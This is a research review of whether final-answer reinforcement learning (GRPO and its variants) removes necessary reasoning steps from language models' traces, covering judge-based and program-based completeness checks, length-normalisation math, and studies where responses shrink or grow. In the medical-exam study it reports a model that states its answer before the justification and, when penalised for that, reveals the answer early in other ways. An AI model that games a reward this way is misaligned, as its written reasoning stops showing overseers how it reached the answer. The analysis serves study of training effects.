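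These results don't contradict the F1 score of 0.90, because Mang and colleagues used a stronger judge, a prompt that listed specific flaws, and flaws that a model had produced naturally. But a judge that agrees with experts on one collection of flaws may not agree with them on another. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a judged score publish how the judge responds to deliberate errors and report the score next to plain Pass@K. Researchers could apply the first recommendation to completeness by deleting one known necessary step from each of several hundred complete traces and counting how many deletions the judge catches.

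### Checking by program

A program can avoid the judge's errors if the problems have a known structure. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a generator of artificial school problems that records how every quantity in a problem depends on the others. In one example, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees. Each estuary also has 2 walruses. The task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has.

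All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. There are 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, each with 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea. Each manatee has 39 organs, which reduces to 16, so the total is 21 × 16 = 336, which reduces to 14.

The record is a dependency graph, with an arrow from each quantity to every quantity computed from it. The necessary steps are the five quantities reached by following the arrows backwards from the question: ilea, manatees, salivary glands, organs per manatee and organs per marsh. The walruses are not needed. The reference trace computes exactly these five, each after the quantities it depends on, and gives each a one-letter name.

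A program then puts a model's trace through four checks:

- Every name must have a definition earlier in the trace.
- Each definition must use exactly the inputs that the graph prescribes.
- The arithmetic must be correct modulo 23.
- The trace must end by defining the quantity in the question.

The graph prescribes adding the number of salivary glands to the number of ilea. A trace that added the number of manatees instead of salivary glands would fail the second check, even though both of those numbers are 21.

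The checks test validity, but a trace that passes them is also complete. It has to define the quantity in the question from its prescribed inputs, those inputs must be defined earlier from their own inputs, and so on back to the numbers in the problem, so no necessary step can be missing. An invalid trace may still be complete, which makes the share of invalid traces an upper limit on the share with missing steps.

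Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They trained the models only to imitate these traces, without reinforcement learning. They then tested the main model on 4,096 problems at each of several difficulty levels, including some harder than any in training.

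| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

The last column gives a share of the correct answers. At 23 operations, the model got 2,376 answers right, and 750 of those had invalid traces. There were also 109 wrong answers with valid traces, because the program checks which quantities a step uses but not how it combines them.

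Of the 750 invalid traces, 366 had faults that a reader could find without the problem, and nearly all of these were traces that the program could not parse. The other 384, like the pencil trace, were coherent but invalid. Their arithmetic was correct and their names were properly defined, and a reader could find their faults only by comparing them with the problem. In 377 of them, some step used the wrong inputs. The answer usually stayed correct because the wrong quantity or result happened to have the right value (234 cases) or because the model later multiplied the error by zero (119 cases).

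Some traces lacked a necessary step, but the categories don't show how many. In one printed example, a step should multiply the number of woodpeckers by the number of organs per woodpecker, but the trace never defines the second quantity and uses another symbol in its place.

The 31.6% figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary mathematics. With only 23 possible values, coincidences are common, and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. The format is also unusually strict, since a trace that reached 14 by another correct route would fail. The pattern itself looks reliable, though. In a second training run, accuracy at 23 operations was more than 10 points lower, but 68% of correct answers again had a valid trace. Doubling the training raised that share only to 71%.

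Two further experiments help interpret missing and extra steps. A model trained to give answers with no trace solved every problem of up to 4 operations and 73% of those with 9, so a small model can do several steps without writing them down. When Puduppully and colleagues instead trained a model on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, needed or not, its traces for 15-operation problems averaged 2.5 unnecessary steps, compared with almost none for the main model. How much a model writes depends heavily on its training examples.

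In this study, a model trained only on perfect examples, without any reward, still produced invalid traces with correct answers. Researchers who find such traces after GRPO therefore can't attribute them to the reward unless they also measured the same model before GRPO.

### Accuracy and completeness in one table

Even with a perfect check, the result depends on which traces are averaged. In an invented example, suppose a model answers 200 problems before and after training, and a trace counts as complete if it states every necessary step.

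| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, complete trace | 72 | 84 |
| Correct answer, incomplete trace | 8 | 36 |
| Wrong answer | 120 | 80 |

With training, accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and the share of all problems with both a correct answer and a complete trace rises from 36% to 42%. But among correct answers, the share with complete traces falls from 90% (72 of 80) to 70% (84 of 120). A researcher could therefore correctly report that completeness rose or that it fell, depending on whether they measured it across all problems or only correct answers.

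The fall from 90% to 70% could come from steps lost in solutions the model could already write, or from incomplete traces on newly solved problems. Tracking individual problems separates the two. Suppose the model still solves all 80 of the original problems, now with 68 complete traces, and that 16 of the 40 newly solved problems have complete traces. Completeness on the original problems has then fallen only from 90% to 85%. The other 15 points of the overall fall come from the newly solved problems, where only 40% of the traces are complete.

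The overall percentages would be the same if 52 of the original 80 problems and 32 of the 40 newly solved ones had complete traces, since the total would again be 84. But completeness on the original problems would have fallen from 90% to 65%, which would be strong evidence of lost steps.

| Question | Figure to use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is the answer right? | Accuracy (Pass@1) | 40% | 60% |
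| How often does a user get a right answer with full working? | Complete correct solutions among all problems (CoT-Pass@1 or Verified Pass@1, if the judge checks only completeness) | 36% | 42% |
| If the answer is right, how likely is full working? | Complete traces among correct answers ($D/C$, pooled over problems) | 90% | 70% |
| Did training remove steps from solutions the model could already write? | Complete traces on the problems solved both times | 90% | 85% |

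The claim that final-answer rewards erode reasoning is about the last row. Chen and colleagues reported only the first.

For newly solved problems, the traces from before training should also be scored for completeness, even though their answers were wrong. They may have lacked just as many steps, in which case training took nothing away. It also helps to sample several responses per problem, because with only one, a problem the model could already solve part of the time can be counted as newly solved by chance.

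## Why might an answer reward remove reasoning steps?

In the pencil example, the full solution and the abridged one received the same advantage, so the reward favored neither. Training could still favor abridged solutions if they are right more often, if GRPO's formula gives extra weight to short correct responses, or if each extra step adds a chance of error. The first explanation has the best support, but on many problems the same effect should lead a model to write more steps instead.

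### When skipping pays

Suppose a model has two styles. With probability $q$ it writes every necessary step, and its answer is then right with probability $p_{\text{full}}$. Otherwise it skips steps and is right with probability $p_{\text{skip}}$. Its expected reward is

$$J=q\,p_{\text{full}}+(1-q)\,p_{\text{skip}}$$

Training adjusts $q$ through a logit $z$, an unbounded number with $q=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of $q$ with respect to $z$ is $q(1-q)$, so

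$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=q(1-q)\,(p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{skip}})$$

Only the difference in success rates decides the direction. Here are two cases with $q=0.5$:

| $p_{\text{full}}$ | $p_{\text{skip}}$ | Gradient | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.25 × (−0.07) = −0.0175 | Fewer full solutions |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 × 0.40 = +0.10 | More full solutions |

This is an illustration, not an estimate. The first pair of numbers is rounded from Chen and colleagues' LogiQA scores for the SFT model, which wrote graphs, and the base model, which answered directly. They did not measure how often a single model was right in each style. The second pair is invented to represent mathematics problems on which written working helps a lot.

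The factor $q(1-q)$ makes entrenched habits slow to change. If the model in the first case wrote full solutions 95% of the time, the gradient would be only −0.0033. But small differences compound, which is easier to see if we treat GRPO as a kind of imitation. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward is close to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own filtered attempts, which means sampling responses, checking the answers, imitating the correct responses and moving away from the wrong ones. On GSM8K, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 78.2% with GRPO and 76.4% with filtered imitation. A 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 55.9% and 55.7%. The gap was wider on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, where the larger model scored 71.4% and 65.9%.

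Now suppose that each round of training makes the model reproduce the mix of styles found among its correct answers. The share of full solutions then becomes

$$q'=\frac{q\,p_{\text{full}}}{q\,p_{\text{full}}+(1-q)\,p_{\text{skip}}}$$

In the first case, it falls from 50% to 46% after one round and to about 18% after ten, if the success rates stay the same. In the second case, it rises to 75% after one round. Real success rates would change, because training also makes the model better at each style. The model gets more practice at the style it uses more, so an early lead for skipping could become self-reinforcing.

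Wen and colleagues prove a version of this result for GRPO itself. For large groups, the expected advantages in the notation above are

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{full}]=\frac{(1-q)(p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{skip}})}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{skip}]=\frac{-q\,(p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{skip}})}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. They conclude that GRPO makes sound reasoning more common, but the proof assumes that traces which are both accurate and complete lead to correct answers more often than all other traces. That is plausible for their two classes, since the second class includes every trace with a mistake in it. It is less safe when the comparison is between complete traces and traces that merely leave something out. If skipping has the higher success rate, the assumption fails, the signs flip, and the same formula predicts that complete traces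 become rarer.

### Guessing, recall and problems that need steps

Multiple-choice questions raise $p_{\text{skip}}$ because a guess is sometimes right. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions with written steps and 20% without, and picks at random from four options when it fails. Its success rates become 0.60 + 0.40/4 = 0.70 with steps and 0.20 + 0.80/4 = 0.40 without. Guessing shrinks the difference from 0.40 to 0.30, which weakens the pressure to write steps but can't reverse it. Skipping steps would succeed more often only if something specifically hurt written solutions, such as a long graph that breaks the required format or a slip in the working that leads to a tempting wrong option.

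If a model memorised the answer to a question during earlier training, $p_{\text{skip}}$ for that question is close to 1, and writing the steps can only introduce mistakes. This is especially plausible for published exam questions, such as those in LogiQA, though nobody has shown that it explains Chen and colleagues' result. A small model may also work out some steps without writing them, as Puduppully and colleagues' models did when trained to answer with no reasoning trace.

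At the other extreme are problems that a model cannot solve without writing steps. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple one-layer network that has to follow a path through a graph. The paper proves that training on final answers alone leads the network to write out the path one point at a time, provided the training data includes enough easy examples. Without them, learning becomes infeasible. This fits the reward-difference model, because a network that almost never reaches the right answer, with or without written steps, receives about the same reward either way.

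Training compares reasoning styles only on the training questions, and a preference learned there may not carry over to other questions. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find two inputs that would make a small program produce a given output. The reward depended only on the inputs the model submitted. On new programs of the same kind, the trained model was about 90% accurate and derived the inputs from the program's structure in 85% of its responses. On three harder sets of problems, it derived them this way in fewer than half of its responses and otherwise tried candidates by brute force. Most failures were loops that ran until the token limit. The traces got longer as the reasoning got worse, so length would have been a misleading measure of the missing reasoning.

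These figures show that training can teach a model to write useful steps on familiar problems without teaching it to do so generally. They compare one trained model on different problems, so they don't show that the reward removed reasoning steps. Pang and Wang nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder problems by mixing in training problems with a single solution, where derivation is more certain to succeed.

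### Dividing by response length

The second explanation lies in the factor $1/L_i$ in Shao and colleagues' GRPO objective. At the first update after sampling, the ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is 1, and rollout $i$ contributes this to the gradient, leaving aside the KL term and the average over the group:

$$g_i=\frac{A_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$$

Each token therefore has weight $A_i/L_i$. With an advantage of +1, a token in a 40-token correct answer has weight 1/40 = 0.025, and a token in a 120-token correct answer has weight 1/120 ≈ 0.0083, a third as much. With an advantage of −1, the weights for wrong answers of the same lengths are −0.025 and −0.0083, so each token in the longer one receives a third of the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, conclude that GRPO favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

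They also show that the division has no basis in the goal of maximising expected reward. The gradient of the expected reward $R$ is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\left[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\right]$$

Here $b$ is any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response. Subtracting it changes nothing on average because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. The formula divides by neither the response length nor the standard deviation of the rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues' corrected method, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), therefore drops both:

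$$A_i^{\text{Dr}}=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G),\qquad g_i^{\text{Dr}}=\frac{A_i^{\text{Dr}}}{C}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$$

The constant $C$ is the same for every response, for example the maximum number of tokens allowed. Tokens in the 40-token and 120-token correct answers now have equal weight. (The group mean includes the response's own reward, but this only rescales the gradient.) *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes the gradient estimates noisier.

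Dropping the standard deviation may also affect skipped steps. The standard deviation of the rewards is 0.33 when 7 of 8 rollouts are correct and 0.5 when 4 of 8 are correct. Dividing by it raises the easier question's weight relative to the harder one by a factor of about 1.5. If easy questions are the ones on which a model can safely skip steps, GRPO gives those questions extra influence.

### Does the length factor favor skipping?

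Much of the effect of the threefold difference in weight can cancel out, which weakens the pressure to skip steps. Suppose the 40-token and 120-token styles are each right half the time. A token in a short response has weight +0.025 when the answer is right and −0.025 when it is wrong, which averages to zero. The smaller weights for the long style also average to zero, so neither style gains.

In fact, with only two styles, the division can never reverse the preference. The style with the higher success rate has a positive expected advantage and the other has a negative one, and dividing by length changes the sizes but not the signs. A reversal needs a third kind of response that drags down the group average. In the invented example below, each style makes up a third of the responses, and the average success rate is 0.60. (Dividing by the standard deviation would scale all the figures equally.)

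| Style | Length | Success rate | Minus the average | Divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 120 | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.0025 |
| Abridged solution | 40 | 0.80 | +0.20 | +0.0050 |
| Misread question | 80 | 0.10 | −0.50 | −0.0063 |

Under Dr. GRPO, the full solution gets the largest push. Under the original formula, the abridged solution gets twice the push of the full one, although it is less accurate. Length normalisation can therefore train a model to omit steps even where writing them improves accuracy, but only when both styles score above the average response.

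In experiments, the effect has shown up mostly in wrong answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems with the original GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Responses got longer during training with both methods, but with the original GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Wrong answers on the test sets were also much longer with the original GRPO than with Dr. GRPO. These results support the claim about wrong answers but don't show that correct answers lost steps.

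Samineni and colleagues predict more specifically that reasoning before correct answers should shrink until cutting more of it would reduce accuracy. Some reasoning remains on hard problems because the model is rarely right without it. They did not find this shrinkage in their own measurements on Countdown. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, correct answers stayed about the same length or grew slightly, although they could still be missing steps. Wrong answers first got shorter and then much longer. They did not grow in this way when the researchers trained the model only to imitate its correct responses, so the lengthening seems to come from training on wrong ones.

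Removing the factor can also create a new imbalance. Some variants of GRPO average over all the tokens in a group, so a 120-token response has three times the total weight of a 40-token response. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that this makes the balance between rewarding and penalising updates depend on response length. If wrong answers are longer, the penalties outweigh the rewards. Averaging within each response before averaging across the group removes this dependence, but it gives every response equal weight however many tokens it has.

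### More steps, more chances to fail

If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and any mistake ruins the answer, it will finish a 10-step solution correctly 74% of the time and a 20-step solution 54% of the time. This is a good argument for removing unnecessary steps, but a weaker one for removing necessary steps, because the model still has to do the same work without writing it out, as part of a larger step.

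A rough calculation shows how the two risks combine. Suppose each written step adds a 1% risk of error, and splitting the work into $n$ steps leaves a further risk of 36%/$n$ from the leaps between them. The total is about 20% with 2 steps, 12% with 6 and 20% with 18. If a reference solution lists 10 necessary steps, the risk at that length is 13.6%, so a model trained on final answers would gain a little by merging some of them. Accumulated error could therefore reduce completeness, but near the best length the gain in accuracy is small. (The numbers are again invented.)

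Several studies find that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranks ten responses to each question from shortest to longest and finds that accuracy usually rises with length and then falls, though for one model on the MATH problems the shortest responses were the most accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's correct answers on MATH averaged 3,204 tokens and its wrong answers 10,436. Much of that gap could come from hard questions, which produce both long traces and wrong answers. The paper also suggests that long traces often come from dead ends, points from which the model is unlikely to recover. If so, the failure causes the length, and shortening the trace would not help.

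A better test is to change response length directly. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) steered a 0.6-billion-parameter model towards longer responses after 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Average length rose from 2,505 to 4,244 tokens, while accuracy fell only from 74.5% to 73.9%, though stronger steering did hurt accuracy. If every extra step carried a substantial risk of error, a 70% increase in length should have lowered accuracy by far more than 0.6 points, so the added text was probably mostly harmless padding or checking.

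*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models whose training differed only in how strictly it controlled response length. Accuracy peaked at an intermediate length, but the accuracy of each model's most common answer kept improving as responses got longer. Longer reasoning thus made individual answers more scattered. This pattern is consistent with errors accumulating within single attempts, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra steps generally make reasoning worse.

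The best reasoning length also depends on how much work a problem needs. *Critical Thinking* (2025) uses problems that can be written as a simple machine moving from state to state, and finds that the reasoning length that gives the highest accuracy rises with the number of moves. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) predicts that the best length falls as models become more capable. If so, small models should benefit from more written steps than large ones, which fits poorly with the trade-off claim.

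### A theory in which the algorithm doesn't matter

Gan, Hao and Liu (2026), in *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?*, also predict a best length, but for a different reason. They treat a trace as a search that moves towards the solution in $L$ noisy steps, and they derive an upper limit on the expected error. Up to constants, it has the form

$$\text{error}\ \lesssim\ R_0+\frac{a}{L}+b\sqrt{L\log L}$$

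where $R_0$ is the training error of the search without noise. The second term falls as the trace gets longer, because a short trace takes large, noisy steps and misses the solution. The third term rises because a long trace can follow accidental details of the particular question, much as a statistical model overfits its data. Harder problems increase $a$ and so lengthen the best trace. More capable models have a larger $b$, which shortens it. The choice of training algorithm does not appear in the formula at all.

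This derivation is not fully rigorous. The term $a/L$ depends on the assumption that each step in a trace of length $L$ moves $1/L$ as far, and the length that minimises an upper bound on the error need not minimise the error. The experiments are more informative. Gan and colleagues trained models with five algorithms (GRPO, PPO, DAPO, Reinforce++ and RLOO) and found that response lengths converged to similar values. DAPO averages over tokens while GRPO averages within each response, so their response lengths should have differed widely if length normalisation controlled length.

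This result is limited evidence because the runs lasted at most 50 steps, which may be too short for a small bias to build up. The algorithms may also have been more alike in code than in their formulas, since Liu, Chen and colleagues found that five popular open-source implementations of PPO divided the loss by response length, although the PPO formula does not.

Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, tested the length factor by removing it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with updates from only correct or only wrong responses. Under the original formula, training on correct responses should encourage short responses and training on wrong ones should encourage long responses, with nothing to cancel either effect. The broad pattern of scores was the same when they removed the length factor with Dr. GRPO's correction. These scores measure accuracy,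 so they give only indirect evidence about length. When the researchers limited responses to 8,192 tokens, the model trained on wrong responses lost 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and the one trained on correct responses lost 3.8, which suggests that the model trained on wrong responses wrote longer traces. With the length factor removed, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points. The gap shrank only from 1.5 to 1.2 points, so the length factor probably explains only part of it.

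The algorithm can still matter when correct and wrong responses no longer contribute about equally. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used GRPO and GSPO in separate runs to train a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images, changing only the loss function. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. Responses grew longer with GRPO and collapsed in length with GSPO. The researchers argue that correct and wrong responses contribute about equally in GRPO, so the length bias has little effect, but GSPO's clipping discards more of the wrong ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and wrong responses no longer offset the preference for short correct answers.

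Liu, Yin and colleagues also kept GSPO and changed the training questions. Response length collapsed when the model trained only on a mixed set of questions about charts, diagrams and science, but grew when they added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning. The reward-difference model would predict this, since harder problems should reduce the success rate of skipping steps more than that of working through them. However, this is evidence about response length, and the researchers did not count which steps the shorter responses left out.

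## Does written reasoning get shorter during training?

There is no general trend. Training on final-answer rewards has shortened the written reasoning of some small models to almost nothing, left it about the same length in others, and made it much longer in others still. It shrank most sharply on multiple-choice questions, while most of the growth occurred on mathematics problems with numerical answers.

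### Collapse on multiple-choice questions

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme shortening, in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts sound as input, on about 40,000 multiple-choice questions about audio clips. They mainly studied a richer reward, but for comparison they also ran ordinary GRPO for 400 steps, with a weight of 0.9 on the correct answer and 0.1 on the layout. Responses in that run were capped at 1,024 tokens, and after a brief plateau their average length fell steadily to nearly zero.

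Accuracy still rose, from 65.2% to 75.2% on MMAU (questions about speech, sounds and music), from 56.7% to 62.2% on MMAR (questions meant to need more reasoning), and from 60.6% to 63.1% on MMSU (questions about spoken language). The test prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the untrained model didn't have the disadvantage that Chen and colleagues' base model had.

One printed response shows how little reasoning was left. In the clip, an uncle does an impression, his nephew corrects him, and the uncle thanks him and says he has been practicing. The question is why the uncle says this, and the right answer is that he thinks his nephew is praising him. The GRPO model wrote a single sentence, which restated a wrong option about imitating Superman. It did not mention the nephew's correction, which is needed to make sense of the uncle's reply. Yu and colleagues chose this example to show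 the advantage of their method, so it may not be typical. But a response of almost no tokens can't contain many intermediate results, and this is the clearest case of a small model gaining accuracy while its written reasoning disappeared.

The pattern was more complicated in Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Med-RLVR*, who trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,178 questions from American medical licensing exams. They used PPO, not GRPO. A correct answer in the right layout earned 1, a wrong answer earned 0 and a broken layout earned −1. They sorted what they saw during training into six stages:

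| Stage | What the model wrote | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some reasoning, without the required tags | Brief |
| 2 | Tagged reasoning that went through the options one by one | Wordy |
| 3 | Tagged reasoning, more to the point | Shorter |
| 4 | The answer at the start of the trace, then a justification | Much shorter |
| 5 | Step-by-step reasoning before the opening tag, with little inside the tags | Longer response |
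| 6 | Reasoning back inside the tags, sometimes still with the answer first | Concise |

By the end, the model was about as accurate on these exams as one trained by SFT to give the answer directly, and about 8 percentage points more accurate on health questions from another benchmark.

For Stage 5, researchers would record a collapse in length if they counted only the tokens inside the tags, but growth if they counted the whole response. In the printed example, the text between the tags is just the name of the diagnosis, "Obstruction of the cystic duct".

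Stage 4 raises a different problem because the model gives its answer before the justification. A language model writes from left to right, so the justification can't have helped to produce the answer, even if it states every necessary step. Zhang and colleagues tried penalising early answers, but the model then revealed the answer early in other ways. Penalising wrong answers made early answers more common. They saw similar patterns in a 7-billion-parameter model, and suggest that the listed options cause this because they leave so few possible answers.

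### Growth on mathematics

Increases in response length first drew attention to this kind of training. Responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 671-billion-parameter model, grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Small models often show the same trend, though Samineni and colleagues found little or no increase in the length of correct answers on Countdown.

The best-controlled example in a small model is Chaudhry's experiment with counting problems, which used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One problem starts with the integers from 3 to 51. The model has to keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square and report the median, taking the lower of the two middle values. The squares are 64, 256, 576, 1024, 1600 and 2304. Reversed, they become 46, 652, 675, 4201, 61 and 4032, so the answer is 652. The problem is hard to solve without writing down intermediate steps, and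 a guess is very unlikely to be right.

Before training, the model's correct responses had a median length of 261 to 617 tokens, depending on the type of problem. The limit was 4,352 tokens, and a response that reached it counted as wrong. The table compares the base model with four runs that used the same mixed-difficulty problems and seed. The harder problems use wider ranges of numbers and 6 to 8 operations instead of 2 to 5.

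| Training | Accuracy, test set | Responses that hit the limit, test set | Responses that hit the limit, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| GRPO, correctness reward | 78.7% | 6.7% | 46.5% |
| GRPO, format-only reward | 63.7% | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| Imitation of correct responses | 70.7% | 2.7% | 12.0% |

Only the correctness reward made the model hit the length limit more often. With random rewards, the share of responses that hit the limit barely changed on the test set and fell on the harder problems, so the growth doesn't seem to be a side effect of running GRPO. The format-only reward went only to responses that finished within the limit, so it directly discouraged very long ones. The growth can't come from dividing by each response's length, because this version of GRPO averaged over all tokens. Each control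 was a single run, but the difference on the harder problems is very large.

The last row shows rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Chaudhry set out to compare with GRPO. This method samples many responses from the base model, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them. Across three sets of training problems, GRPO was 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate on the test set than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Imitation made responses hit the limit less often, as expected, since none of the training examples had reached it. Most training examples also came from easy problems; on the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses were for hard problems.

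GRPO also learns from wrong responses, and Samineni and colleagues identified this as the likely cause of lengthening. But GRPO differed from imitation in other ways too, such as drawing new responses from the current model at each of its 300 steps. Repeating the imitation procedure three times, with new responses each time, closed about 30% of the accuracy gap in one comparison and did not make the model hit the limit more often.

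The length limit may have lowered the accuracy figures, because some unfinished responses might have reached the right answer. On the test set, this can't explain GRPO's advantage. GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points even if every unfinished response from the imitation model would have been right and every unfinished one from GRPO wrong. On the harder problems, 20% to 55% of GRPO responses were unfinished, which is too many to support a conclusion.

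Chaudhry then doubled the limit at test time, without retraining, for models trained on problems that the base model sometimes solved. GRPO's lead over imitation grew from 10.9 to 15.0 points on the test set and from 3.0 to 11.5 on the harder problems. Some of the long traces would therefore have reached a correct answer if given more room. Others may never have reached one, since 11% to 31% of the GRPO responses to the harder problems were still unfinished at the doubled limit.

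### What predicts the direction?

These runs differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can suggest causes but can't establish them.

| Study | Model | Task | Reward | Length at the start | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 7 billion, audio | Multiple-choice questions about sound | Answer and format | At most 1,024 tokens | Fell to almost nothing |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 billion | Multiple-choice medical questions | Answer and format | Brief | Rose and fell, twice |
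| Chaudhry | 4 billion | Counting problems | Answer | Median of 261 to 617 tokens for correct responses | Rose |
| *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* | 1.7 billion | Mathematics | Answer | Under 8,000 tokens for at least 95% of responses | Rose or fell, depending on batch settings |

The difficulty of the training problems is the best-supported explanation for changes in response length, because Chaudhry varied it while keeping the model and reward fixed. After GRPO on easy problems only, 3.0% of responses on the test set reached the length limit, fewer than before training. After GRPO on a mix of easy, medium and hard problems, 8.7% did. On the harder problems, the shares were 26.2% after easy-only training and 47.5% after mixed training. Similarly, the responses of Liu, Yin and colleagues' image-reading model stopped collapsing in length when the researchers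 added harder mathematics problems to the training set.

The answer format is a plausible cause, but the evidence for it is weaker. The shortening in the audio and medical studies occurred on multiple-choice questions, as did the shortening Chen and colleagues noticed on LogiQA. However, guessing alone shouldn't make a model prefer to skip useful steps, and many of these questions may need few written steps whatever their format. A medical question can depend on one remembered fact, and Yu and colleagues note that some audio questions need only accurate hearing. Researchers would have to train models on the same questions with and without the options to isolate the effect of the format.

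How much a model's reasoning can shrink depends partly on how long it is at the start. Small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 begin with traces of thousands of tokens. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports that a brief extra round of reinforcement learning on a handful of problems shortened such traces considerably, with little or no loss of accuracy. A base model whose traces start at a few hundred tokens has less to cut and more room to add. But initial length alone does not determine whether traces shrink or grow, since the medical model's traces started short and still shrank.

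A tight token limit can make traces shorter, because a response that exceeds the limit gets no reward. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives results for ThinkPrune, a method that lowers the limit in stages during training. ThinkPrune cut the average response of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 from 9,988 tokens to 5,810, while average accuracy went from 42.3% to 42.2%. Chaudhry's limit was about seven times the highest median length, which left plenty of room for responses to grow.

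Training settings unrelated to the task can also reverse the trend. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* describes two ways of training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same mathematics problems. When the model wrote responses to 512 questions and was then updated on 32 questions at a time, responses got shorter and accuracy fell. The later updates in this setup used responses from an outdated version of the model. When the model wrote responses to 64 questions and was updated once on all of them, responses got longer and accuracy stayed stable.

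In the unstable run, the reasoning got shorter because training was going wrong, not because shorter reasoning earned more reward. That explanation may not apply to Chen and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy rose.

Even a direct attempt to favor short responses can fail. The same paper tested a method that samples 16 responses to each question and trains only on the 8 shortest. In two models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, responses were longer than without the filter. The paper suggests this happened because the filter also discarded long wrong responses, so the models never learned to avoid them.

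### Is a shorter trace less complete?

Written reasoning does not necessarily get shorter during training, but it does in one example from Zhang and colleagues, who print traces from stages 3 and 6 for the same question. A man has chest pain, and the model has to choose which drug to add to his aspirin. The stage 3 trace is 104 words long. It lists clopidogrel among the drugs he should get, without giving a reason, and then dismisses each of the four other options as "not the best choice for this patient". The stage 6 trace uses 34 words to explain that the man needs antiplatelet therapy and that clopidogrel is a common antiplatelet drug. The shorter trace is arguably more complete because it links the diagnosis to the drug. This is one selected pair, but it shows that a trace can lose two-thirds of its length without losing a necessary step.

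A less direct test is to shorten traces by different amounts and see when accuracy falls. It should fall if the deleted text was necessary work that the model can't do silently, but not if the text was repetition. An early version of *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compared two small models using rewards that penalised length to different degrees. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy generally rose with length and stronger penalties consistently lowered it, so the penalties seem to have removed useful reasoning or kept the model from learning it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, moderate penalties gave the best results, so part of its usual output was unnecessary.

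It would be tempting to conclude that base models need all their text and imitators of large reasoning models don't, but the later version complicates this. Qwen3-4B-Base, also a base model, scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens and only 19.5% with responses of more than 12,000. On AIME 2025, which was harder for the models, its accuracy rose with length over the whole range tested, from 13.3% to 21.5%. The best length therefore depends on the problems as well as the model. (Each AIME set has only 30 questions, so small differences are unreliable.)

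In the model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, answers were more scattered among the longest responses, but among the shortest, even the most common answer was more often wrong. This would be expected if strong penalties had removed necessary reasoning, since removing only repetition shouldn't make a model settle on the wrong answer. The paper calls this under-thinking, though it did not check which steps were missing.

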